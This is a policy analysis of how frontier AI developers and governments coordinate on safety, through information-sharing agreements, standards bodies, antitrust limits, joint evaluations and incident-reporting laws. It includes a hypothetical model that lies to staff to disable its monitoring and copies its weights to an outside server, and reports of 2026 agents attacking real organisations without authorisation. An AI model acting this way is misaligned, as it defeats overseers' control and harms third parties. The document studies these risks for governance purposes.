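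Only members receive the information, so outsiders can't free-ride on it directly. But the Forum has announced no rule that cuts off a member that reads the warnings and sends none, although the threat of losing access made companies contribute in the reporting game. The Forum has only six members, so a company that never shared anything would stand out, whereas it wouldn't among the thousands in an ISAC. The other members would find it much harder to notice a company that shared its minor flaws and withheld a serious one.

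The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged information in all three categories, including collections of jailbreaks. The Forum has also begun to use the agreement to produce material for common tests, developing evaluation datasets and guidance for questions that have both legitimate and dangerous uses, for instance in biology.

The Forum did not report the number of warnings or give an example of a model that a company fixed because of one, and it has an interest in reporting success. The update is good evidence that the channel works, but weak evidence of how much the companies share through it.

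The Forum also planned to try voluntary sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. A newcomer that joined on the existing terms would sign one agreement instead of six separate contracts.

### Twenty months to a signature

In July 2023, the Frontier Model Forum received its mandate to set up a sharing mechanism. Its members signed the agreement on 28 March 2025, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. Those twenty months are the best available indication, though a rough one, of how long AI developers take to negotiate a multi-party agreement.

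The time between the Frontier Model Forum's mandate and the signed agreement probably overstates how long the bargaining took. The Forum describes about a year of work with members' experts and lawyers to define the scope and establish legal protections. Before that, it was a new organisation with staff to hire, and two of the six companies hadn't yet joined. After the signing, however, the Forum still had to design the detailed protocols, which it did over the following year. It reported successful sharing 31 months after it received the mandate.

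The trade talks that Moser and Rose studied took 28 months on average, so twenty months isn't unusually slow. OpenAI and Anthropic organised their 2025 tests within weeks, but that was a single exercise on models already on sale. A fairer comparison would be the time needed to negotiate fifteen pairwise agreements covering the same three categories.

Pairwise agreements could have been faster than a shared one and still taken more work. Suppose the first pair had needed a year to settle the scope and the legal protections, and the other fourteen pairs had then copied its text and finished in parallel within two months. All fifteen agreements would have been ready in fourteen months, six months sooner than the shared agreement. But each would have needed review by two legal departments, which makes thirty reviews instead of six.

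Twenty months is also long compared with the time between important models. OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering, seventeen months after the Forum received its mandate. Much of the delay probably won't recur, though. If the next new risk fits one of the three categories, members can warn one another immediately, whereas companies without an agreement would have to consult their lawyers first.

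### Warnings that benefit the sender

In April 2026, news outlets reported that leading developers were sharing information about attempts to copy their models through distillation. A developer gains directly by warning its rivals about a copier. If they block the copier too, it can't switch to their models, and everyone avoids a cheap new competitor. Suppose preparing the warning lowers the sender's payoff by 1 and the rivals' response raises it by 2. In the reporting game, *c* is then −1 instead of 6, so the developer sends the warning even without repeated dealings, a threat of expulsion, or any warnings in return.

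Sharing information about copying is therefore weak evidence of whether companies would report their own failures. It might still help such reporting indirectly, because security staff at rival companies get to know one another and their lawyers get used to the channel. It also creates a legal problem that an ordinary safety warning doesn't, since companies that jointly block a company for copying are acting together against a competitor.

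The 2026 FLARE-AI survey found little evidence that developers pass flaw reports to their competitors. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Forum. Its exchanges are confidential, so outside researchers could miss them, and a company might share jailbreaks that its own staff discovered while withholding reports from outsiders. Members may also share very little. The Forum could help settle this without naming companies by publishing yearly totals for each category, how long companies took to send a warning, and how often a recipient found the same flaw in its own models.

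### A standards authority modelled on FINRA

The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) would go further than the FMF by writing rules. It began with Demis Hassabis's July 2026 proposal for a US organisation to test the most powerful models before release. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes him as expecting its funding to "likely mostly come from industry", since it would need highly paid experts and a lot of computing power. ETV Bharat reports that he thought it could be a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation like FINRA.

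FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is a private body that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. The law requires most brokers that deal with the public to belong to it. FINRA can fine or expel its members, and expulsion largely ends their business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves most of FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

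Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a standards body before Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. They first wanted federal oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, but the draft didn't win enough support inside the administration. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* attributes the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

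The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in late September that they would go ahead without government oversight. According to 李, SAFA's planned work includes:

- supporting outside tests of models before release
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- spelling out how companies should carry out promises they have already made
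- certifying independent auditors

The working group hadn't decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. CAISI already does some of this testing for the government, but some members doubted that it had the resources to keep up. The group was considering Sriram Krishnan, a former Trump adviser on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, a former Biden science adviser, among others, to run SAFA.

The evidence suggests that SAFA is still a plan, although at least one news aggregator says it has already started work. In late September the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. An Axios article from early December, republished as Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), reviews the industry's actions since September and mentions no launch. Neither the three companies nor a major news outlet is known to have announced one by then.

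SAFA could save its members work by certifying each auditor once for all of them. If six developers each assessed four auditors separately, they would need up to 24 assessments, while SAFA would need four. Common incident rules would also require companies to report incidents, which the FMF agreement does not.

However, SAFA would lack the powers that make FINRA effective. Nobody would have to join, no public agency would review its rules, and the companies haven't said how it would enforce them. An expelled developer could keep selling its models. Expulsion would be a serious penalty only if others relied on SAFA's judgment, for example if insurers or government buyers required certified models.

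The companies haven't settled the membership either. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models (which anyone can download and modify) would probably be outside the first round of assessments, though SAFA's standards might apply to them once their models became capable enough. SAFA would define that threshold itself, but a company that hasn't joined has no obligation to accept it. SpaceXAI and Nvidia, which both had models that did badly in Gray Swan's tests, aren't among the founders.

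A person who had worked with the FMF doubted that another organisation would solve much, and told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create new bodies to respond to public concern. That is a reasonable worry about a second industry body in three years. SAFA could address it by publishing how often its tests delayed or changed a model.

### The White House accord

The broadest agreement among the large American developers, and one of the least demanding, is a voluntary accord signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns the developer of Grok). The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* describes what appears to be the same document under another name. Each company promises "robust internal controls" on its models, an internal team to run those controls, an external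 auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the work.

Officials and the companies met on 3 December to set dates, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies agreed that by 31 December they would have the team and the auditor in place and announce how they would check that models don't enter other computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have the board committees meet by then.

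The accord fits Thompson and Verdier's expectation that uniform terms will be undemanding when some parties are reluctant. Meta and Nvidia signed, although their chief executives had opposed new oversight. In return, the accord lets each company choose its own auditor and write its own controls, so two companies could comply fully and still produce results that nobody could compare.

It also creates no duties between the companies, not even to warn one another. Each makes the same promises to the government and the public. The lack of mutual duties may be why the agreement was quick to conclude. The FMF agreement took twenty months, while this one was signed 17 days after Amodei's essay, although officials may have started drafting it before then.

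The Cato Institute suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could punish a company that breaks its public promises. The agency can act against companies that deceive consumers, but it would struggle to prove that a company's controls weren't "robust". It could much more easily prove that a company had missed a deadline for hiring an auditor, so the December meeting may have made the accord more enforceable even though it added little to what companies must do.

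Ten AI companies made broader promises in November, when they and six governments backed the Paris call for AI safety and security. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the companies agreed to permit some independent testing, give early warnings and follow common technical standards. Google and Meta hadn't signed, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

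| Agreement | Companies | What it asks of them | If a company doesn't comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMF, March 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Voluntary warnings to other members | No penalty announced |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX | Internal controls and an outside audit | Possible action by the Federal Trade Commission |
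| Paris call, November 2026 | Ten, including Anthropic, Cohere, Mistral and OpenAI | Some independent testing, early warnings, common standards | Unclear |
| SAFA, planned | Founders: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Common rules for tests, incidents and auditors | Not settled |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI appear in every row. They would have four agreements, with different partners and wording, whereas in theory a multi-party agreement saves effort by replacing many texts with one. They could avoid much of the duplication if SAFA's incident rules used the same definitions as the FMF's categories and if auditors hired under the accord could apply SAFA's tests.

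### What competition law allows

All these arrangements bring competitors together, which is legally risky in the United States. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as those that fix prices or divide up customers, regardless of the reasons for them. For most others, they weigh the benefits against the harm to competition. Private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses, so even weak claims matter. A 1% chance of losing a case over $1 billion in damage has an expected cost of $30 million, before legal fees.

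Joint safety testing usually carries less antitrust risk. A 1984 law, which Congress later extended, requires courts to weigh the benefits of joint research. Companies that notify the government of their venture in time pay only for actual losses if they lose an antitrust case. The law probably covers joint work on how to test for a dangerous capability, but it is less certain to cover routine tests of finished commercial products.

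Congress gave similar protection to standards bodies in 2004. To qualify, a body must be open, balance different interests, follow fair procedures and allow appeals. The protection covers the body but not the companies that take part in it. SAFA could therefore reduce its own legal risk by admitting outsiders, but Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would still be legally responsible for their conduct within it.

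Safety standards have harmed competitors before. In the 1970s, an executive at a boiler safety device company sat on a committee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. He helped draft an inquiry to the society, and its reply implied that a device made by a smaller rival, Hydrolevel, was unsafe. His company's salespeople used the reply to discourage customers from buying Hydrolevel's device. The Supreme Court held the society liable in 1982, even though it had gained nothing. If an OpenAI employee on a SAFA committee helped to fail a competitor's model, SAFA might also be held liable.

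Incident sharing usually carries little antitrust risk if companies stick to technical facts, such as how a model escaped and which safeguard failed. The risk rises if the same message mentions prices, customers or the date of a delayed launch, because rivals could use such details to compete less. A hub can remove these details before forwarding the report. The Frontier Model Forum says its legal and technical arrangements protect intellectual property and ensure that members comply with antitrust law.

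The 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information protects companies that share signs of attack or ways to defend against them. This protection is stronger for warnings about hackers than for reports of a model's own behaviour, which companies have the most reason to withhold.

### Why an agreed pause is riskier

A promise by competitors to slow down development resembles a limit on output, which courts treat severely. A safety motive may not excuse it. American engineers once had a professional rule against competing on price, which they defended by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978 because, under antitrust law, competition is presumed to be desirable and a profession can't decide otherwise.

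Companies that cooperate on a technology can also cooperate to delay it. In the 1950s, American carmakers agreed to share patents on devices that reduce exhaust pollution. In 1969, the Justice Department accused them of using their cooperation to hold back the devices, and they settled without admitting it. AI developers who met to discuss how fast to release models would need to show that they weren't delaying safety features or just avoiding the expense of competing.

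*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Amodei, in his September essay, asked for an antitrust waiver so that competing developers could discuss joint limits on their pace. OpenAI replied that no waiver was needed. That position is easier to defend for common tests and incident reports than for an agreement to slow down. The lawsuit against four developers over an alleged slowdown shows that someone is willing to sue over such an agreement, whether or not the suit succeeds.

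*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse and proposes a structure for safety talks instead. The suspicion is understandable, since a broad exemption could cover talks that have little to do with safety. But an exemption could be narrow. For example, it could allow companies to discuss a pause after a particular test result, require officials to attend, and expire after a year.

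How well developers are protected from antitrust claims also depends on who grants the protection. The Justice Department can promise not to sue, but private plaintiffs and the states still could. Congress could pass an exemption that binds everyone. The Defense Production Act already gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government sponsors and supervises. The Attorney General must first find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. The government used this law during the COVID-19 pandemic to let makers and distributors of medical supplies coordinate. It has never used the law to slow a technology, so a court might not accept that extension.

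Without any waiver, developers could agree on a test and let each company decide alone what to do if its model fails. A decision that a company really makes by itself isn't an agreement, so the Sherman Act's ban on collusion doesn't apply. But no company can be sure that its rivals will stop too, which brings back the coordination failure the agreement was meant to solve. Publishing the results would help a little, because customers and regulators could then pressure any company that released a failing model.

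### Whether more parties mean more legal risk

An agreement between just two companies can violate the Sherman Act, so developers can't avoid the law by making pairwise agreements. Until December 2024, federal guidelines said that officials would usually not challenge a collaboration if its members together held no more than 20% of the market, but OpenAI and Anthropic alone would probably exceed that share under most definitions of the frontier AI market.

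Separate contracts with one central party can count as an agreement among everyone who signs them. In the 1990s, the retailer Toys "R" Us persuaded toy makers, one by one, not to sell certain toys to discount warehouse clubs. The makers went along on condition that their competitors did too, and a federal court treated the separate deals as a joint boycott. AI developers might want similar conditions in their contracts with a testing institute, so that nobody has to report alone. Such conditions would probably be harmless for sharing safety information, but a promise not to release a model as long as competitors also hold back would look much more like the toy case.

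Adding parties to an agreement changes which accusation its members are most likely to face. If three companies set a standard, those left out can accuse them of deliberate exclusion. If every large developer joins, exclusion is harder to allege but collusion is easier to allege, because customers have nowhere else to go when all the members slow down. A large group is therefore safer for writing a test, and a small one is somewhat safer for agreeing on a pause, though agreeing on a pause isn't safe in either.

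Larger groups also protect confidentiality better. When two companies share reports only with each other, each knows who sent a report. In a group of six, a hub can remove the sender's name, leaving each recipient with five possible senders. Officials once used similar reasoning for surveys of health care prices and costs, and normally didn't object if an outside party ran the survey, the data were more than three months old, and at least five companies contributed, with none supplying more than a quarter of any figure. They withdrew this guidance in 2023, partly because modern software can often work out who supplied what. Detailed AI incident reports would be even easier to trace.

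One shared agreement also takes less effort to clear with the authorities. Companies can ask the Justice Department to state in a letter whether it intends to challenge a planned arrangement. Six developers need only one letter if they share an agreement, but might need several if they sign pairwise agreements with different terms. Even if every pair started from the same template, officials would still have to check what each had changed.

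### Rules that incumbents write for their rivals

The companies that would fund SAFA would also compete with the developers it judged. Aidan Gomez of Cohere, who accepts the need for guardrails, has accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel". His company later signed the Paris call alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests his objection to common standards depends on who controls them.

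David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, argues in the article that Ya Libnan republished that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of the rules Amodei wants, but companies that make many small, customised models can't. If testing and auditing cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but 20% for one that earns $100 million.

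*Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion piece in The American Conservative that opposes Anthropic's plans, claims that Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years as an evaluator. The figure therefore needs confirmation. If it is right and the contract covers only evaluation, Anthropic would be spending almost twice as much each year as the whole American nuclear industry spends on INPO. Many small companies could not afford even a tenth of the reported amount.

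Exempting all small companies would go too far. Safety advocates point out that smaller models can be dangerous too, especially when anyone can download them and remove their safeguards. A threshold based on what a model can do, as SAFA suggests, is better than one based on the size of its developer. But the founders would still have a reason to set the threshold so that it covers a rival's next model, and to choose tests that their own models already pass.

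Open membership and outside governance could answer much of this objection. Gadinis (2026) argues in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* for independent standard-setting and auditing in place of a regulator that the White House controls. SAFA could admit any developer that met published conditions, charge fees in proportion to revenue and give most board seats to people from outside the industry. FINRA's board has more public members than industry members. SAFA could also try each new test on outsiders' models before adopting it, which would reveal problems such as the errors Anthropic's tools caused in OpenAI's models.

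Open membership can be abused, however. In 1980, the National Fire Protection Association voted on whether its electrical code should allow plastic pipes for wiring. Steel companies had recruited 230 people to join and vote no, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the steel companies could be liable under antitrust law. A developer with thousands of employees could pack a meeting the same way, so SAFA would need to limit each company to one vote and guarantee seats to people who don't build models.

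Outside governors also need enough money and expertise to disagree with the industry. If the three founders supply the budget and most of the engineers, a board of distinguished outsiders may approve whatever the founders propose. A levy that companies couldn't withdraw after an unfavourable test would help, as would permanent technical staff.

Some of these difficulties would disappear if Congress set the rules. Developers that obey the same law don't need an agreement with one another, and the courts generally protect companies that lobby for a law together. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) now proposes legislation that would require risk assessment, testing and embedded evaluators. He has argued that only a legal mandate can guarantee that every company complies. But Sacks's complaint about fixed costs was aimed at this plan, and it applies to a statute as much as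 to a private standard. Large developers can also afford more lobbyists than small ones while Congress writes the statute.

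## Government agreements and mandatory incident reporting

A law binds developers only where a government has authority over them, so governments have also started to coordinate with one another. In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which connects their safety institutes and similar offices. Its 2024 mission statement lists Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. A year later, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made the UK its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

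### Three joint tests

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined the network's three published testing exercises and found no later one.

| | Autumn 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Singapore, UK, US | At least nine, led by Singapore | Nine (all but the US), led by Singapore and the UK |
| Models | Llama-3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Two anonymous models for fraud and leaks, two for hacking |
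| Languages | Several, including Swahili and Yoruba | Ten | Nine for fraud and leaks |
| Tasks | School maths, reading, general knowledge | Harmful requests and jailbreaks | Fraud, leaks of sensitive information, hacking exercises |

The first exercise was a trial of the process. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* describes weekly meetings at which the three institutes compared their choices, such as how much randomness to allow in the model's answers. (AISI stands for AI Safety Institute.)

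*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the second exercise, human reviewers judged an average of 85% of one model's answers acceptable, and 74% of the other's. In the third exercise, the models worked as agents that could use simulated tools such as email. They passed an average of only 46% and 23% of tasks, according to *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). The two exercises used different models and tasks, so the drop isn't a precise measure of how much harder it is to make agents safe.

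These exercises provide little evidence about how much institutes' results would differ if each ran the same test. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading an exercise always ran the models themselves. In the second exercise, Japan and Australia repeated Singapore's tests in Japanese and Mandarin with a slightly different computing setup, but the summary of results doesn't show how much their scores differed.

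The same results can produce different scores. In the third exercise, Canada's section gives one model's pass rate in English as 57.1%, while France's section gives 60%. The two countries may have treated unclassifiable cases differently. Leaving out eight such cases from the 156 tasks would be enough to explain the gap.

Disagreements about grading were larger. Seah and colleagues used two AI models as judges, which disagreed with human reviewers on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. For example, some agents began a harmful task and then stopped to ask the user a question. Human reviewers counted this as a failure, but some AI judges counted it as a pass because the agent hadn't finished. Developers who share a test for escapes would have to settle similar questions, such as whether a model fails if it finds a way out but doesn't use it.

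National law can also make a shared question unsuitable. The second exercise included a request involving T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* to test whether models would help violate copyright. Canada's reviewers pointed out that the poem's copyright had expired there in 2016.

### What a common protocol took

Neither Vij and colleagues nor Seah and colleagues give staff hours or spending, but their reports show some of the work involved. The second exercise required more than 6,000 newly translated prompts, and its report lists 46 contributors. The third required translations of about 1,200 tasks and 1,000 software tools, and its report lists 70 contributors. If an institute translated a name in a task but not in the matching tool, the tool could fail, so people had to check the translations by hand.

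Much of this work came from testing in several languages. Developers that tested only in English would avoid that part, but they would still have to write tasks, agree on grading and read the results. Reusing the same systems helps. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* reports that common testing infrastructure made joint work more efficient.

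The hacking tests suggest that a protocol doesn't have to fix every detail. The UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office first ran the same baseline, then changed one setting at a time. The choice of task set affected success most. One of the two models also did worse when its answers were more random, although the report's analysis and summary differ on which one. Changing the instructions or removing one tool had no significant effect, but with only two models and wide margins of error, this is weak evidence for leaving those two settings to each institute.

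The network finished its first guidance on best practice in July 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). That was twenty months after the network's launch, as long as the six developers took to sign their sharing agreement. The guidance advises outside evaluators on topics such as how to choose tests and make results comparable, but it doesn't set a binding test. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* shows why a stricter text would be hard to agree on. Participants at the 2025 meeting in San Diego couldn't settle how flexible a common template for test reports should be.

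Having one institute run the tests saves work but makes the others dependent on it. Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya or Canada had run a model in any of the exercises. Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring method. The automatic judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and Kenya, which knew Kiswahili best, didn't control how the judges worked. Adan and colleagues recommend giving every participant direct access to the models and letting each lead at least one part of the work. This would cost more, but a small developer in a common testing scheme would have good reason to ask for the same.

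### Governments that work in pairs

The US and UK institutes have had access to models that the wider network didn't test. Their first joint results covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tested before its release in October 2024. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) reports that they ran "separate but complementary tests" and that only the American results on biology became public. NIST describes the same division of work for OpenAI's o1. UK AISI also lists a later joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3's hacking abilities.

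Dividing the work lets two institutes cover more ground in the short time before a release, but it doesn't show whether they would get the same result. So even this close pair didn't need a fully common protocol to help each other.

The United States and China have agreed to much less. After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. The two governments used different names for the dialogue. A channel could help if, for instance, an American company's agents broke into Chinese computers and the Chinese government had to decide whether the attack was deliberate.

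But a channel doesn't oblige anyone to answer. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, even though the two militaries already had a telephone link. The US government also can't pass on information about incidents it doesn't know about, and when it announced the AI channel, no federal law specifically required AI developers to report them.

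### What institutes should tell one another

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) weighs the arguments for and against sharing with the whole network. If institutes agree on methods, developers face fewer conflicting demands and have less reason to move to the country with the weakest standards. Sharing also builds trust and keeps institutes from repeating one another's work.

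However, a leak could help criminals or rival states, because a description of how to draw out a model's dangerous abilities is also a guide to misusing it. Companies may also stop cooperating with an institute that passes on their secrets. Thurnherr adds that if everyone uses the same methods, they may all make the same mistakes, so some duplication is worth keeping.

| Her recommendation | Examples |
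|---|---|
| Share by default | Testing standards and software, definitions of an AI incident |
| Decide case by case | Detailed test methods, early research, results after a model's release |
| Don't share with the whole network | Results before release, access to unreleased models, detailed reports of cyber incidents at developers |

She would still consider sharing the last group with a trusted partner. The risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients. If each has an independent 2% chance of leaking a document, the risk is 2% with one partner and about 17% with nine. This fits what the institutes did, since the network tested models that were already available while the US and UK examined new ones together. The risk also makes incident reports, which developers would find most useful, among the hardest things to share widely.

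Part of Thurnherr's argument depends on the institutes being unable to compel disclosure. A company can punish an institute for sharing too much by withholding information only if no law requires the company to provide it. She expects the balance to change if institutes gain the power to compel disclosure.

### Three reporting laws

The EU's AI Act has two reporting routes. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. According to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., 2026), this article has applied since August 2026, but the EU has postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028. The other route matters more to frontier developers because it covers the most capable general-purpose models. The Act requires developers of these models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a code of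 practice sets deadlines. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined, but the duty in the Act applies whether or not a company signs.

California's SB 53 covers developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power. New York's RAISE Act originally defined incidents more broadly, but amendments in 2026 brought its definition close to California's.

| | EU, general-purpose models | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
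|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; lasting disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of fundamental rights; serious cybersecurity breaches | Injury or death after the theft of a model's weights or loss of control over it; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer by its model | Close to California's definition |
| First report | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
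| Recipient | EU AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Confidentiality | Officials must protect trade secrets | Exempt from public records requests | Similar to California's |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| In force | Duty since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |

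California counts harm as catastrophic if a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Its penalties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

### One incident, three reports

Suppose that in 2027 developer A discovers that one of its released models, working as an agent inside the company, lied to staff to get its monitoring switched off and then copied its own weights to a rented server. Nobody is hurt, but A concludes that the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The table counts days from the discovery.

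| | New York | EU | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why it qualifies | Deception to defeat the developer's controls | Serious cybersecurity breach | Deception to defeat the developer's controls |
| First report | Day 3 | Day 5 | Day 15 |
| Main contents | Much the same as California's | Harm, chain of events, model involved, the company's response | Date, why the incident qualifies, short description, whether it involved internal use |
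| Later reports | No fixed schedule | Updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolution | Optional corrections |

If A files its first European report on day 5 and resolves the incident on day 40, it must file an update by day 33 and a final report by day 100. The final report includes the root cause and any related pattern, such as earlier near misses. New York gets its report first, when A knows least about the incident. A's lawyers must then check that each later report is consistent with the earlier ones, or explain why the facts have changed.

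Suppose instead that the model deceived nobody and copied its weights using a password that staff had left in a file. The EU's code would still require a report, but California and New York probably wouldn't, because they require reports of lost weights only if the loss leads to injury or death. A rival developer would want to know in either case, since its own agents might also find a password.

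### What the duty leaves unsolved

A legal duty to report forbids developers from keeping qualifying incidents to themselves. Each developer also knows that its rivals have the same duty, which removes the coordination failure without any agreement between them.

Whether developers comply depends on the penalty and the chance that someone finds out. Suppose a company with annual revenue of $20 billion expects an honest report to cost it $20 million in lost business. The maximum European fine would be $600 million, so if the company cared only about the fine, any chance above about 3.3% of having to pay it would make reporting worthwhile. California's $1 million fine wouldn't be enough even if discovery were certain. But the scandal of a cover-up could cost far more than either fine.

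None of these offices monitors developers' day-to-day work, so they mostly learn of an incident from the company or from someone who works there. Records may also be deleted before an incident is discovered. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that European law requires providers to keep logs of high-risk systems for only six months, and an attacker who gradually alters an agent's memory might go unnoticed for longer. The duties also fall on developers rather than on the institutes that test their models. UK AISI, one such institute, chose to disclose that agents in one of its own tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

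The laws do even less to pass on what the offices learn. California's office may send a report to the governor, legislators, other state agencies and the federal government. From 2027 it must publish an anonymized summary each year. If A reported its incident in March 2027, developer B might first read about it in January 2028, in too little detail to fix its own models. None of the three laws creates a service like INPO's to pass lessons on to every developer.

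If six developers each report to three government offices, they have eighteen reporting relationships, none of which connects one developer to another. Pairwise agreements among all six would number only fifteen. More laws would add more reporting relationships of this kind. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

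### What a common form would save

The OECD published a common reporting framework in February 2025. It has 29 fields, of which seven are mandatory. They cover matters such as what happened, when, how severe the harm was and what the AI system was for. Governments don't have to use it.

Suppose A spends 200 hours investigating its incident, plus 10 hours filling in a form and 15 hours on legal review for each of three offices, a total of 275 hours. With a common form, it might spend 10 hours on the first version and 2 hours adapting it for each of the other two offices, for a total of 259 hours, about 6% less. If the offices also accepted one another's reports, A would need only one form and one review, and the total would be 225 hours, 18% less than the original 275. These figures are invented, but the investigation probably takes most of the time, and A would have to do it under any of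 these arrangements.

A common form would be more useful to governments because they could count similar incidents the same way and notice when the same failure had occurred in several countries. It wouldn't give them the same deadlines, thresholds or confidentiality rules, though. The OECD treats an event as an incident only if it caused harm and puts events that could cause harm in a separate category, so governments using the same form could still disagree about whether a near miss should be reported on it.

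The OECD's fields may also be too general for failures of AI agents. Drawing on 23 experts, Pustozerova and colleagues recommend recording an agent's memory, its tools, how freely it could act, and any messages it exchanged with other agents. They focus on attacks against agents but think the same details could help when an agent itself causes harm. Developers could agree on a technical attachment with these details to accompany whatever form each government requires.

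California has gone further than a common form. Its emergency office may designate a federal reporting rule at least as strict as the state's own, and a developer can then comply with California's law by following the federal rule. The provision doesn't cover reports to New York or the EU, but other governments could copy it.

### Candour and legal protection

The FMF's worry that reporting duties reduce candour has some basis. If a warning to a competitor might later show when a company discovered an incident, its lawyers will want to approve every message. The company may also avoid investigating a strange result closely, because reporting deadlines start when it discovers an incident. Detailed reports are also attractive to thieves, and experts consulted by Pustozerova and colleagues warned that reports could leak and that attackers could target the reporting system.

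A legal duty to report doesn't necessarily make people more guarded if the law also protects them. In 2001, Denmark made reporting compulsory for air traffic controllers and pilots but promised confidentiality and freedom from punishment for most mistakes. Reports from controllers rose from about 15 in the year before the system began to more than 900 in its first year. But these reports came from individuals who mainly feared punishment, whereas a company may fear losing customers more than a fine.

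AI laws currently protect employees who report problems better than companies that do. California forbids retaliation against certain safety staff who disclose serious dangers, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. European whistleblower protection has covered violations of the AI Act since August 2026. These rules make problems easier to detect but don't make management more willing to report them. California also exempts companies' reports from public records requests, but this helps management only a little because it doesn't give the company immunity from lawsuits or penalties.

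A 2022 American law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure combines a duty to report with stronger protection for the companies that do. It requires companies to report major attacks, but regulators can't penalise a company based on information they learned solely from its report, and courts can't admit the report as evidence. An AI law could do the same and extend the protection to warnings that a developer sends to its competitors. The protection would need limits, or a company could hide damaging logs from injured people by attaching them to a report. The 2022 law deals with this by protecting only the report and material created solely to prepare it.

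## The agent incidents of 2026 as case studies

In 2026, AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into outside organisations' computer systems during tests of the models' hacking abilities. Nobody had authorised them to attack real targets. The companies have since published enough dates to work out roughly whether an agreement to share warnings would have prevented any of these incidents.

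### Who knew, and when

Irregular, which appears in four rows of the table, is a security company that tests models for AI developers. A dash means no published date is known.

| Incident | Event | Developer noticed | Affected party told | Other developers told | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
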